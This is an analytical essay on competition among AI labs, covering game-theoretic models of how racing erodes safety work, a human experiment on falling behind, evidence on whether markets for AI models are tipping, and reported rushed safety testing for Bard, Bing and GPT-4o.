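In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) solve the case of two teams that know each other's capabilities. If the leader is ahead by Δ, its safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, and the risk of disaster is 1 minus that level.

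Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.25 ahead, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the follower accepts defeat, its expected payoff is 0.25, half of the leader's 50 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. To win, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.25, and its payoff would then be less than 0.25, so it has no reason to cut further. The leader can't add safety without letting the follower overtake it, so the race carries a 50 per cent risk of disaster.

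With a lead of 0.4 the risk falls to 20 per cent, and with a lead of 0.5 it disappears. If the teams are level, each keeps doing less safety work than the other until neither does any, and disaster is certain.

### When a small advantage decides less

The extreme result for level teams depends on the assumption that even the smallest advantage guarantees victory. Emery and colleagues replaced this with a chance of winning that rises gradually with performance. The race's decisiveness, *m*, is how steeply that chance rises. If a team level with its rival gives up 0.1 of safety, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 per cent when *m* is 4, and to 73 per cent when *m* is 10. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the case in which *m* is infinite.

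For two teams that know they are level, these equations give a safety level of 2 divided by *m* times *e*, again up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, both teams are fully safe when *m* is 2, but the disaster risk is 44 per cent when *m* is 4 and 78 per cent when it is 10. Being level is therefore dangerous only if winning matters enough to the teams and a small advantage has enough effect on who wins.

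Solving the same equations for teams that are apart, with *m* at 4 and enmity at 0.9, gives the following results.

| Leader's advantage | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 32% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 10% |

The follower takes more risk as it falls behind, but the overall risk drops because the more careful leader usually wins. The drop also depends on the original model's assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues tried a version in which the loser's safety matters too, and for plausible settings, the danger rose as it counted for more. Losers tend to be the weaker teams, which take less care with safety, and every team has less reason to be careful when the outcome partly depends on others' care.

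What teams know about each other also affects the risk. Teams cut safety when they learn that they are close, and feel less pressure to do so when they learn that they are far apart. Emery and colleagues compared races in which everyone knows all the capabilities with races in which each team knows only its own. In a highly decisive race, the first effect is larger, so public knowledge makes the race more dangerous on average. In a less decisive race, public knowledge makes it safer on average. In one of their examples, the switch comes when *m* is about 6. In both kinds of race, the risk is still higher when teams discover that they are level.

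This averaging matters for AI labs because they partly reveal their positions by releasing models. Greater openness could make a typical contest safer while increasing the pressure in the few contests about to be decided by a narrow margin. In the draft's least dangerous case, teams don't even know their own capability, which is hard to imagine for a lab that tests its models.

### A month's head start

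Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a related measure in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model, three labs divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The more a lab puts into capability research, the sooner it gets through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

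A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. If there is none, each lab ends with a business worth *B*, and one also wins a prize. Contest sensitivity, *κ*, measures how strongly the labs' arrival dates affect their chances of winning the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by the exponential of *κ*. Gan sets *κ* at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrive together.

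Suppose three labs are level and the prize is worth 3*B*. Each lab expects its own *B* plus a one-third chance of the prize, or 2*B* in total. If one lab speeds up enough to arrive a month earlier, it gets its money a month sooner, which is worth 0.25 per cent of that total at Gan's discount rate of 3 per cent a year. Its chance of winning also rises by *κ* × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth 0.05*B*, or 2.5 per cent of the total. Arriving a month earlier is therefore worth 2.75 per cent of the lab's expected total.

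The downside of speeding up is the added risk of catastrophe. Gan measures this risk by the monthly hazard, which adds up over the takeoff period. Each of the three labs contributes a third of the industry's hazard, so if all three arriving a month earlier would add *V* to the total, one lab arriving a month earlier adds only *V*/3. The lab gains by speeding up as long as *V*/3 is below 2.75 per cent, so it stops speeding up when *V* reaches about 8.3 per cent.

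Gan calls this figure the racing hurdle. For *N* labs it is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *r* is the monthly discount rate and *π* is the prize's share of the total value at stake, here one half. Without the contest, the hurdle would be only 0.75 per cent. With it, a month's delay has to remove 11 times as much danger before a lab will accept it. If one rule set the pace for every lab, the hurdle would be 0.25 per cent, because the labs together bear the whole hazard and one of them gets the prize at any speed.

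Gan calculated what labs would do at several levels of contest sensitivity. The hurdles in the second and fourth rows follow from the formula.

| Contest sensitivity | Hurdle, per month | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Half the baseline | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Baseline | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
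| Double the baseline | 15.8% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The last increase is small because the labs already put all their computing power into capability research, except for the 5 per cent that goes to safety research in every row.

### What Gan's percentages depend on

The catastrophe figures are based on an assumed 75 per cent and are not estimates of the danger from real AI labs. Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that racing labs would put half of their computing power into capability research, and set *κ* to the value that would make them choose that half. The other percentages show what follows from the 75 per cent if the contest becomes more or less decisive.

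Gan also ran the model with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The hurdle that fits labs' assumed behaviour falls to 1.7 per cent, and the contest explains less of their speed. Below about 12 per cent, no value of *κ* fits at all. With so little danger to restrain them, labs would exceed the assumed research share even if arriving first won them nothing. (Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have reported medians of 5 to 10 per cent, though for questions that differ from the model's.)

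The contest's effect is also hard to separate from the effect of each lab bearing only a third of the hazard it creates. The two effects multiply each other, because a lab that ignores most of the danger responds more strongly to any reward for speed. At the 75 per cent setting, removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. If each lab already counted all the hazard from its own research, removing the contest would close only 39 per cent of the original gap.

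The model treats a lab's speed as its safety choice, so it offers little direct evidence about skipped tests. Gan does examine a rule requiring every lab to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of computing power. The labs respond by moving more computing power from customers to capability research, and the risk falls from 75 to 54 per cent. It would fall to 4 per cent if a common rule also limited their speed. For the same reason, Gan doubts that September's voluntary White House accord, which sets no limit on speed, would slow the race.

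In the model, a lead matters only if a lab can keep it. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full consequences of the pace they shared. Labs would then slow down as much as they would under a common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, so they would still compete for a lead to some extent.

A single lab achieves much less by slowing down alone. If one of Gan's three labs slows to the pace a common rule would set, the others reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk is still 57 per cent.

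The model's most important limit for the timing argument is that each lab chooses one research share and keeps it throughout the race. A month's head start is also worth the same whenever the lab gains it. The table's rows therefore compare different contests and can't show pressure rising within one. If contest sensitivity rose as a real market approached tipping, the hurdle formula suggests that labs would then accept less delay, but Gan didn't test this inference.

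Gan built the late peak in danger into the model as an assumption. Research speeds up as AI improves, so at full speed the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half takes 3. Gan puts three quarters of the hazard in those last 3 months. Cutting safety research would still do more harm early, because what a lab learns keeps protecting its later models. The model doesn't include tests of individual systems, but skipping a test would presumably do the most harm in those last months, when the systems are most dangerous.

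That dangerous period may not fall before the market tips, because it depends on how capable the models are, while tipping depends on customers. A market could tip years before its products became dangerous, and then any slack would come in time to be useful. But the market could also still be undecided when dangerous systems arrived, and then the pressure to skip tests would be heaviest when skipping them was most dangerous.

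### Two rivals or many

In Gan's main version, the hurdle is 5.0 per cent with two labs, 8.3 per cent with three and 10.6 per cent with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more firms bring more danger. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed.

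Polborn, one of the three, had come to a different conclusion a year earlier. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), he found that two rivals are generally the worst case when the prize isn't too large compared with the loss from a catastrophe, and that additional rivals reduce recklessness. He reasons that a small improvement is less likely to change the winner in a crowded field. If *N* players are level, the extra chance of winning from such an improvement is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 1/4 for two players, 2/9 for three and 3/16 for four.

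The same fraction appears in Gan's derivation as 1/3 × 2/3. The two models differ in how much of the danger a player counts. In Polborn's model, the risk of catastrophe depends only on the least cautious player, so anyone who goes further than the rest raises it by the full amount, however many players there are. In Gan's main version, the total hazard at a given speed stays the same when a lab joins, and each lab's share of it shrinks. If each lab instead carries a fixed amount of hazard, the part of the hurdle that comes from the contest peaks at three labs and then falls. The overall danger still grows as labs are added in the cases Gan calculated, up to five labs, because more labs could cause a disaster.

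The number of rivals is therefore a poor guide unless we know whether their risks add up. If several labs might each lose control of a dangerous system, the situation is closer to Gan's case. If the labs build nearly identical systems with the same hidden flaw, the most reckless lab may matter far more than the number of labs, as in Polborn's case.

Polborn's model also shows that fear of a shared disaster may do little to make players careful. Total recklessness is always an equilibrium, because a player whose rivals are all reckless would give up its chance of winning by being careful, without making anyone safer. If a small advantage is decisive enough, total recklessness is the only equilibrium, even when every player cares far more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning.

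### Racing for a prize that isn't worth the risk

Suppose the first of two labs to build a system would earn 100, but the system has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs each lab 200. A lab with no rival would expect to gain 60 and lose 80, so it wouldn't build the system. If its rival will build the system anyway, the lab expects to lose 80 by staying out but only 50 by joining the race, because joining gives it an even chance of the prize. Each lab might hold back if it trusted the other to do so, but if either expects a race, both will race.

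Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical number of firms, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. Wioletta Dziuda explains that they race "because other firms are racing" (UChicago Harris, 2026). More resources always speed up the race, but they make it safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms also spend more on safety, and more dangerous when there are more.

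*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar situation the "suicide region". Firms there deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to end up worse off, because the winner gets nearly all the benefit while everyone shares the catastrophe. The paper argues that well-designed legal liability could still deter them. Lawsuits would be impossible after a total catastrophe, but the same fault might instead cause a smaller accident, and a firm can't tell in advance which it will be. Fear of paying for the smaller accident would therefore make both less likely.

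A firm that races only because it fears a rival should stop when the rival gives up, but one that still expects a positive return from its next system has less reason to stop.

### The leader, the close follower and the distant follower

The closing-contest illustration can show which firm is most restrained by shared risk. As before, a firm with one month left gains 0.25 units of lead by skipping the safety test. But now the 5 per cent risk is of a disaster that destroys the prize of 100 for both firms, and each also loses something else, such as its existing business. The last column of the table gives the smallest additional loss that would make the firm run the test, assuming that its rival runs its own.

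| Position | Chance of winning if it runs the test | Additional loss needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units ahead | 98% | 0 |
| 1 unit ahead | 84% | 17 |
| Level | 50% | 138 |
| 1 unit behind | 16% | 113 |
| 2 units behind | 2% | 31 |
| 3 units behind | 0.1% | 3 |

Level firms are the hardest to restrain, and a close follower is nearly as hard. The potential loss needed to make a firm run the test is almost seven times as large for a firm 1 unit behind as for a firm 1 unit ahead. Skipping the test raises both firms' chances of winning by about the same amount, or slightly more for the follower, but the leader has more to lose because it already has most of the prize.

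The distant follower has little of the prize to lose, but it also has little to gain from skipping the test, so a moderate stake in avoiding disaster is enough to restrain it. A lab with a profitable business elsewhere might have such a stake, but a start-up that will close if it loses may not, so it could take risks that a larger company in the same position would refuse.

These figures depend on how much a follower can gain from one gamble. If a desperate follower could move several units ahead, stronger restraint would be needed than the table implies. With more time left, a distant follower would also have a better chance of catching up, so the positions in the table would matter less.

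### An experiment on falling behind

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), an older paper co-written by one of the researchers behind the main experiment, uses a model to compare short races with long ones. Players earn a little in every round, and the winner gets a large prize at the end. Unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast but may suffer a setback that wipes out what they have earned. Players tend to copy whoever does well.

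In one example from Han and colleagues, a player who is always unsafe has a 60 per cent chance of a setback. Unsafe players take over when the prize is close enough to be worth far more than the earnings from each round, while safe players do better when it is so far away that those earnings matter more. This fits the idea that a nearby prize increases the temptation to be unsafe. But the example compares races of different lengths, and a firm near the end of a long race would also have years of earnings to lose.

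Domingos and Han put people into a similar game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The main analysis covers 338 participants, recruited online and matched in pairs. Each participant played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development every round. A safe choice moved the company forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved it 1.5 steps and paid more that round.

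As in the race game described earlier, only the winner of the final prize risked a setback. A winner that had been unsafe in every round faced a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing all its earnings, depending on the version of the game. The chance was proportionately lower if the winner had been unsafe in only some rounds.

Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither of the main ones. People chose safe development no more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. Their scores on a separate test of willingness to take risks also did not predict how often they chose unsafe development.

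The finding about falling behind comes from a later, exploratory analysis. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead reduced a participant's odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). That p-value is just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and the analysis adjusted for what each participant had done in the first round. Without this adjustment, the result was not significant (coefficient −0.238, p = 0.113).

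The effect of position also varied with what the participant had just done. If a participant had been unsafe in the previous round while the rival had been safe, the coefficients add up to about +0.17, so a lead was no longer associated with greater caution. Some participants may have got ahead by being unsafe and then continued. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea that followers cut more corners than leaders.

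The rival's last move had a stronger effect. Seeing the rival choose unsafe development raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 80 per cent for a participant who was level with the rival and had just been safe. Being two steps behind had roughly the same effect, but a rival would need four rounds of unsafe development to open that gap while the participant stayed safe. The effect of the rival's last move was significant with or without the first-round adjustment, although Domingos and Han warn that these associations may not be causal.

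If labs respond in the same way, one lab's cut to safety could set off a series of cuts at any stage of a contest. Pressure could then come in sudden bursts even in a market that never tips. However, participants saw every choice their rival made, while a lab may see only that its rival launched early.

The experiment didn't include shared catastrophe risk, since a setback hurt only the participant who suffered it. Seven AI models played the same kind of game in *Humans Are More Diverse*, but they differed in how they responded to being ahead or behind. Some also recalled the rules well but tracked the state of the game poorly, so the models' choices do little to confirm the human result.

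Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied people with more at stake, examining how weightlifters' risk-taking varies with their rank partway through a competition. Lifters announce each weight before attempting it, so observers can see how much risk they meant to take as well as whether they succeeded. Domingos and Han cite the study as part of the evidence that risk-taking depends on relative standing, among other things. However, only the lifter bears the consequences of a failed lift, so it resembles a commercial gamble more than a skipped safety test.

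A lifter also knows which attempt is the last, whereas participants in the AI race didn't know which round would be. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Someone in round 12 had no more reason to expect the end than someone in round 6, so the experiment tests the effect of position but can't show whether people cut more corners as the end approaches. To test that, researchers could show a countdown to only some pairs, then compare choices between pairs with the same gap between rivals.

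## Whether the markets for AI models are tipping

AI labs also don't know which round of their contest will be the last. To judge whether they are in the window before a market tips, we have to look at costs, customers' habits and how close rivals are to each other.

### Why a few labs might end up with most of the customers

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) compare AI labs with the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many of those platforms competed fiercely and lost money for years before a shake-out left one or a few with large profits. In 2024, AI labs' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Prices that low could mean the market will stay competitive, but we would also expect them in the years before a shake-out.

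Training a leading model is expensive, but using it to answer one more question costs little. The same model can correct code and plan a holiday, so a lab can spread the cost of training over many kinds of customer. Spending on computing power for leading models had been growing about threefold a year. If the cost of keeping up grows faster than sales, fewer labs can afford it. For example, if the market yields $60 billion a year after running costs, and staying at the frontier costs each lab $10 billion a year, the market can support six labs. If the market then doubles while the cost triples, it can support only four.

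Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or sales would grow faster. So far, sales have grown faster at Anthropic, which published a prospectus for its planned stock market listing in October 2026. According to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* in *The Indian Express*, the company's computing and infrastructure costs rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion a year later, but fell from 201 to 55 per cent of revenue. Anthropic has also signed deals for data centres, chips and other computing capacity that could cost it as much as $807 billion over ten years, by a *New York Times* count, and few newcomers could make commitments on that scale.

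Labs can learn from their users too, though Korinek and Vipra don't think user data is the main source of better models. Someone who uses ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, also doesn't gain much when other people join. Habit may matter more, because people who are used to one assistant may not look for another.

A company might also come to dominate through vertical integration, which means controlling several stages of production. Google designs its own AI chips, trains models on them and builds those models into Gmail and its office software. A company in that position can steer customers to its own model or make it harder for rivals to get chips and data. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of cloud computing (computing power rented over the internet). It was also developing competing models, and Korinek and Vipra thought it could use its position to "strangle OpenAI".

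### Why customers still have a choice

*Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of tipping. Three of the four researchers work for Charles River Associates, an economics consultancy, and have advised Microsoft and other technology firms on competition cases. Farronato joined an Anthropic advisory council after the team collected its data.

The team looked for three forces that had helped earlier internet markets to tip: network effects, learning from users' data, and free products that newcomers could not undercut. It judged network effects and learning from data to be weak in AI so far. Labs also charge for their better models, because each answer uses costly computing power, so a newcomer can try to win customers with a lower price. (There is less room for that with basic chatbots, which often have a free version.)

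Asoni and colleagues also surveyed people in business and other organisations in May 2025. Of the 281 who answered the question about models, 80 per cent said their organisation used more than one, and 38 per cent said at least four. Only 0.5 per cent of the people on the mailing list took part, so the respondents may not be typical. An organisation that uses four models may also use one of them for nearly all its work.

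Having several suppliers is useful only if they are about equally good. Korinek and Vipra calculated that in November 2024, users comparing answers from the two top-ranked models would have preferred OpenAI's to Google's about 55 per cent of the time, which is close to an even split.

Customers can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in May 2026 that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests. A short lag limits what the leading lab can charge, because customers will pay extra only for what its model does better than an open-weight one.

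The lag is longer for some tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists later estimates of six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly. Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests, so the lag on customers' own work could be longer than the index implies.

Open models matter less to the argument about vertical integration, because someone still has to supply the chips. Asoni and colleagues counted about 85 companies developing models but only about five making AI chips, so a market with many models could still depend on a few chip suppliers.

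### Seventeen new leaders, but often the same lab

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for nearly as long. From February 2024 through June 2026, Epoch counted 17 leading models, which stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks.

This count makes the lead look more fragile than it was, because Epoch counted models rather than labs, and a lab's new model can overtake its old one. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini at the top. Grouping Epoch's scores by lab shows that OpenAI led from September 2024 to March 2025, from April to November 2025, and from December 2025 until at least the end of June 2026. Google led during the two gaps, which lasted about three weeks each.

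Each of OpenAI's completed runs lasted between six and seven and a half months. Its third run had already lasted more than six months when the data ended, so it is too early to say whether OpenAI's leads are getting longer.

But OpenAI's lead could shrink quickly. In April 2026 it released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3, five points above the best model from any other lab, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equaled about four months of progress. Seven weeks later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 161.0 and cut the gap to 0.3 points, or about a week of progress.

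ProPakistani reported in June that Fable 5 had taken first place by one point, but GPT-5.5 Pro led again in Epoch's later scores. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so some of the changes in the lead may be noise.

### Chatbots, business access and coding agents

Labs sell their models in several markets, and one could tip while the others stay divided. Consumer assistants seem the most likely to tip. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and in late 2024 OpenAI still had far more users than its rivals, even though their models were nearly as good. A flat monthly fee discourages people from paying for several assistants. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations also becomes harder to replace, an example of what Hagiu and Wright describe as within-user learning.

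But Google and Microsoft can offer assistants inside software that people already use. The consumer market might therefore settle on a few large suppliers rather than one.

Businesses often use models through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to a lab's computers. They mostly pay for what they use, so they can send some requests to another lab without cancelling anything. Switching still takes work, because a company has to check that its software works with the new model.

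Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warned that some large customers could cut or stop their spending. Companies routinely include such warnings, but this one would be less plausible if customers were firmly locked in.

By September 2026, Anthropic's existing customers were also spending about $900 for every $100 they had spent a year earlier. This is evidence of demand rather than lock-in, because the same customers may have increased their spending with other labs just as quickly.

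Coding agents are AI systems that write and change software with little supervision. Switching between them should be fairly easy, because the customer keeps the code and can run the same tests on it whichever agent wrote it. A company may still stay with one agent because its employees are used to it or because it is linked to other tools. Labs can also learn from which changes programmers accept, and can use a better agent to build their next model. The contest over coding agents could therefore affect the other two markets.

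### OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue

At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for about 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, including 30 per cent through Microsoft's products. Google DeepMind had 7 per cent. Those shares are now badly out of date. Revenue figures are newer, but they are a rougher guide to whether one lab is extending its lead.

News reports usually give a run rate, an unaudited figure that scales recent revenue up to a full year. OpenAI's finance chief said its run rate had passed $20 billion in 2025. *The Business Times* put it above $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

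Anthropic's prospectus gives the revenue it actually recorded, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported for the first half of 2026. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* adds that $11.56 billion of this came in the second quarter, and that Anthropic left its run rate blank. The table multiplies each quarter's revenue by four to make it comparable with the run rates. (A prospectus must include audited annual accounts, but figures for part of a year are usually unaudited.)

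| Period | Lab | Revenue at a yearly rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI | Over $20 billion | Company statement, unaudited |
| January–March 2026 | Anthropic | $19 billion | Prospectus, quarter × 4 |
| April–June 2026 | Anthropic | $46 billion | Prospectus, quarter × 4 |
| End of July 2026 | Anthropic | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Over $40 billion | Press report, unaudited |
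| September 2026 | OpenAI | Near $70 billion | Unnamed sources |

Anthropic recorded only $4.59 billion in revenue in all of 2025, but it seems to have overtaken OpenAI by the summer of 2026. OpenAI may have caught up by late September, but its reported rise from $40 billion to $70 billion in seven weeks is so large that the two figures may not measure the same thing. The labs may also count sales made through cloud companies differently.

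Even with those doubts, the figures make it unlikely that the market had already tipped towards OpenAI. They don't rule out a market in which two labs leave all the others behind. They also don't separate chatbots from business sales, so OpenAI could be winning one market while Anthropic wins another.

### A lead that comes from automated research

A lab's lead could also grow without locking customers in. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the lab with the best model uses it to help build the next one sooner than its rivals can, then uses that better model to help build the one after. Customers could be free to switch and still choose the same lab because no other lab had a model as good.

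Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose a model takes six months to build. Each new model makes research 20 per cent faster, but the next improvement is 30 per cent harder to find. The next model takes 6.5 months and the one after that about 7, so progress slows. If each model made research 40 per cent faster instead, the next two would take about 5.6 and 5.2 months, and progress would keep accelerating.

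Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. It may still speed up research. Anthropic reported the same month that its Claude models led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures.

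The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. Suppose the 26 per cent is a share of working time. Even if that work now took no time, the research would still take 74 per cent as long as before, making it about 35 per cent faster, unless the rest of the work sped up too.

Faster research can widen the leader's advantage in capability even if its lead in time stays the same. A follower that goes through the same stages four months later, and speeds up by the same amount at each stage, stays four months behind. A four-month lead amounts to just under 5 points when the top score rises by 14 points a year, and to more than 9 when it rises twice as fast. Customers who would overlook the smaller gap might switch because of the larger one.

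The leader would also gain time if it could buy more computing power than the follower had at the same stage. It would lose time if the follower could copy its methods or use its released models for research. Korinek and Vipra note that labs have published less about their methods since ChatGPT appeared, which makes copying harder. If a lab also kept its best model for its own researchers, rivals could fall behind before customers noticed any difference.

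### Which signs of a window are present

Four signs would suggest that a market is approaching tipping. The table compares them with the evidence available by late 2026.

| Sign | Evidence | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers switch less | Most organisations surveyed in 2025 used several models, but one survey can't show a trend | Unknown |
| Leads last longer | OpenAI has led for months at a time, but Anthropic almost caught up within seven weeks | Not clearly |
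| Rivals leave | Large companies absorbed several start-ups in 2024, while new labs raised money | Partly |
| Firms sign exclusive contracts | OpenAI restricted its investors in 2024, but Anthropic buys computing power from several rivals | Partly |

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid it $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of leading models helped cause these deals. But new companies were still entering the market. Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three top-ranked models within 17 months of its founding, and in 2025 investors reportedly valued new labs founded by former OpenAI executives at tens of billions of dollars.

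When OpenAI raised money in October 2024, it asked investors, including the chipmaker Nvidia, not to fund its rivals. Such a restriction can deprive competitors of money and chips. But Anthropic now has contracts for computing power with Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, all of which develop competing models. These companies could refuse to renew the contracts, but for now they earn money when Anthropic grows.

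On this evidence, the market for business access doesn't look close to having a single winner. The consumer market is harder to judge without good data on switching. Automated research could change either market quickly. The best early sign would be a growing gap between labs' unreleased models, which outsiders can't see.

### Why a false alarm can still create pressure

At the end of 2023, there was a strong case that the market for AI models was tipping toward OpenAI, but rivals caught up with GPT-4 within a year. GPT-4 had led for most of 2023, OpenAI's models had more than two-thirds of the market, and Microsoft had exclusive rights to supply OpenAI with cloud computing. Asoni and colleagues recall that OpenAI seemed close to becoming "uncatchable". By November 2024, 16 labs had models that outperformed the original GPT-4.

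A window is harder to recognise at the time than afterwards, because a lead that will last can look exactly like one that won't. The evidence also arrives late. Anthropic's revenue for the spring of 2026, for example, didn't become public until October.

A lab may have good reason to act on signs that are probably wrong. Suppose a market is in a real window in one quarter out of 20. The signs appear in 80 per cent of those quarters, but also in 20 per cent of the others. A lab that sees the signs therefore has only about a 17 per cent chance of being in a real window. Suppose also that a week's lead is worth $1 billion in a real window and $100 million at any other time. A lab that sees the signs should value the week at about $260 million, more than two and a half times what it is worth outside a window. A lab that is certain the window is real will value the week at $1 billion, even if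 the lab is mistaken.

There is some evidence that labs think in these terms. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if this fails. A prospectus has to warn investors about what could go wrong, so the claim may overstate what Anthropic's managers believe. If they do believe it, they will feel pressure to act before it is too late, even while their customers remain free to leave.

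## AI labs' safety decisions compared with the state of competition

If AI labs follow the peak pattern, most of their cuts to safety work should fall in periods when a lasting lead seemed to be at stake. Under the steady pattern, cuts should appear before ordinary releases every year.

The market evidence suggests that a lasting lead seemed possible in late 2023 and again in 2026. At the end of 2023, there was a strong case that the market was tipping towards OpenAI. In 2024 and 2025, the labs were close together and no lead looked permanent. In 2026, some labs came to think that AI able to build better AI might give one of them a lasting lead. If pressure on safety peaks when such a lead seems possible, we should see safety cuts in 2023 and 2026, with few in between.

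A lab can drop or shorten a safety step, or it can change its rules to allow this later. A rule change is weaker evidence of a cut because it doesn't immediately remove any safety work.

### The chatbot launches of early 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. The next day Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and used its technology, released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited number of users. Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

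No company had yet won the chatbot market, but chatbots seemed likely to reopen competition in search. Google had long dominated search, with about 90 per cent of the market to Bing's roughly 3 per cent. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of search advertising was worth $2 billion in revenue. Google was much like Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist, which has the most at stake when a newcomer is sure to launch.

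The *New York Times* article *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* reported in April 2023 that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop Bard's release because they believed the chatbot made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Bloomberg reported the same month that Jen Gennai, who led the reviewers' group, had overruled an evaluation that found Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior managers, and that a limited, experimental launch was appropriate.

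According to the *Times*, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace told colleagues in an email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things they could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term just because it started first, sometimes by only weeks. Within days of the Bing release, users found that the chatbot could turn hostile in long conversations, and Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. The company said it could improve such a product only by letting people use it.

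Schillace's reasoning is close to the motive behind the peak pattern, which is that a small lead now decides who wins later. But the rush came as the contest opened rather than building up as the market neared a decision. Besanko and colleagues' price war has the same timing, because the most is at stake before the first sale. Later in 2023, when OpenAI looked most likely to dominate the market, labs were adding safety rules. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December. Such rules constrain a lab little until a model reaches one of their thresholds, so they don't prove that the pressure was low, but they don't fit a cluster of safety cuts.

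### One week for GPT-4o and days for o3

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Rivals had roughly caught up with GPT-4 by then. In July, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI's testers had squeezed their safety work into one week to meet the launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team that ran the tests also denied skimping on them, but said that staff had agreed not to work that way again.

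OpenAI seems to have set the deadline around a rival's schedule. Nobody quoted in the reports claimed that GPT-4o would decide who dominated the market, so this kind of rush can happen before an ordinary release in a continuing rivalry.

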